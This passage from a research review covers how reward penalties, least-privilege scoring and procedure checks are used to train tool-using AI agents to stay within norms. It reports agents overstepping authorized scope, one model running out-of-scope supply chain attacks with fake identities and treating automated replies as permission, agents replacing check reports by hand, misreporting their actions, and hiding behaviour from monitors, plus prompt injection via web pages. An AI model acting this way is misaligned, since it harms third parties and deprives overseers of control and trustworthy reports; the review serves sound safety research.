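A further difficulty with adding a multiplier to GRPO is that raising it can fail to penalize violations more strongly. Suppose eight runs all finish the task with a reward of 1, but two of them violate the norm. If each violating run loses λ for the violation, the six compliant runs score 1 and the other two score 1 − λ. The standard deviation of these scores is proportional to λ, so dividing by it gives advantages of 0.58 for the compliant runs and −1.73 for the violating ones, whether λ is 0.1 or 10.

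*Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports this problem in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It solves the problem by keeping the multiplier in the advantage, where the division can't cancel it. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots, does this by standardizing reward and cost separately before combining them with the multiplier.

*Safety as a Budget* also corrects the cost scores, using a few hundred labelled responses. If a scorer rates every reply 0.1 too high and the budget is 0.05, even a harmless model appears over budget, and the multiplier keeps rising. With both corrections, harm on held-out prompts was 4.8%, compared with 8.9% under ordinary GRPO. Neither paper tested a tool-using agent, but the same arithmetic applies to any model trained this way.

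### Charging for the worst step

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, use fixed penalties and measure mainly the worst step of a run. Their norm is least privilege, the security principle that a program should use only the authority it needs. A checking program rates every command from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, including changing data, reaching outside the environment and reading secrets. For each kind it calculates

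excess = max(0, highest level in the run − level the task needs)

If a task needs a level of 0.3 for changing data and the agent reaches 0.8, the excess is 0.5. A second command at 0.8 does not increase this figure, though a smaller, capped term also counts excess at individual steps. Simply summing the excess across commands would count both in full, but many trivial excesses could then outweigh one serious one.

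The measure doesn't detect every harmful combination. If a task allows the agent to read a password and contact an outside server, sending the password to that server might not exceed either level. Catching this would require separate checks on forbidden actions and on the final state.

A finished task with sufficient evidence earns 0.80, and the excess term has a weight of 0.20. If that term is 0.5, the run still earns 0.70, while a run that doesn't finish can earn at most 0.30. A run that succeeds with too much authority therefore ranks above a careful run that fails, which a strict constraint would not allow. Tu and Tu point out that most of their terms are not potential-based, because they want the penalties to change which policy is best, which was also the aim of ethics shaping.

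Blocked commands also lower the reward and have the largest penalty weight, so training discourages this agent from proposing them. An agent lacks that incentive if it is rewarded for the actions a shield substitutes for its own.

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of runs that succeeded safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the share that succeeded with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finishing more tasks, not from avoiding excess authority. These figures are for the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the model from that run succeeded safely 97.63% of the time, compared with about 86% for the other two.

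Tu and Tu recommend such training in addition to permission checks, which have their own weaknesses. According to figures they cite from Anthropic, users of its coding agent Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests. Anthropic then introduced classifiers to make these decisions, but they missed 17% of a set of 52 overeager actions. In an outside test, the miss rate was as high as 81%, and more than a third of the actions fell outside what the classifiers checked.

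### Scoring the procedure

Checking whether an agent achieved the right result is easier than checking whether it followed the rules along the way. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair software components and run checks that produce reports. After training on the task, it repaired everything, ran the checks and then replaced the passing reports by hand. The reports were true and the components worked, but the rules required the checks to generate the reports. The original model had followed the procedure. A cost function based only on the outcome would have assigned zero cost to both the original and trained models.

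*AgentLTL* (2026) scores the record of an agent's tool calls against weighted rules. Like the temporal logic behind early shields, these rules can describe the order of events, such as calling one tool before another. When the score became part of a GRPO reward, both compliance and answer accuracy improved.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores complete runs on the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the final response and helpfulness. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) classifies users' prompts and tools' outputs as benign, malicious or sensitive, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agent learns to carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions (*Beyond Task Completion*, 2026). Both teams report better safety with little loss of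 usefulness.

These methods include the norm in the reward, so helpfulness may offset a violation. *AgentBoundary* (2026) avoids this in evaluation by reporting success, unsafe behaviour and over-refusal separately. It counts a run as unsafe even if the agent only proposes a forbidden side effect.

### Staying within authorized scope

The relevant norm is often what the user has authorized the agent to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) builds a benchmark from 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. The same action can be fine for one user and a violation for another, so a fixed list of harmful acts isn't enough. In an encouraging example from *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, one agent made 9 external requests under a narrow permission and 17 under a wider one, staying within the limit both times.

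*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents whose accounts let them do more than their users have asked for. In its experiments, agents overstepped only when the forbidden option appeared in their list of choices. A competitive goal led them to overstep, and they did so more often when a payoff was stated. Blocking the action prevented the harm it would have caused, but an agent could still misreport its state while staying within its authorized scope.

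The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found overstepping in a much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI ran the tests in a simulation, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. In its attacks, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects.

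Clearer instructions only partly helped. After AISI specified that only the listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Teaching an agent to ask for confirmation, as Sha and colleagues do, therefore protects people only if a person answers and the agent waits for that answer.

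AISI's main caveat is that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI's normal safeguards should also block such attacks. The 29.2% figure describes what the model attempts with no filter in place, so it doesn't estimate how often the released product would attack someone.

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. On 28 September 2026 it said that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi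 Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the balance between persistence and staying in scope as difficult.

Inaccurate reports also make violations harder to measure and train away. Penalizing the behaviour a monitor detects can teach a model to conceal it rather than stop it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also amplify behaviour that depends on whether the model is being watched.

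OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November with tighter restrictions on cyber use, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. On 1 December, AISI announced that a version without those safeguards had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in all 12 attempts. AISI had asked the model to break in, so the test measured its ability, not whether it stays within scope. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a misconfigured router let the model reach protected systems more directly than AISI had intended. Developers who rely on a network boundary to contain an agent could make a similar mistake.
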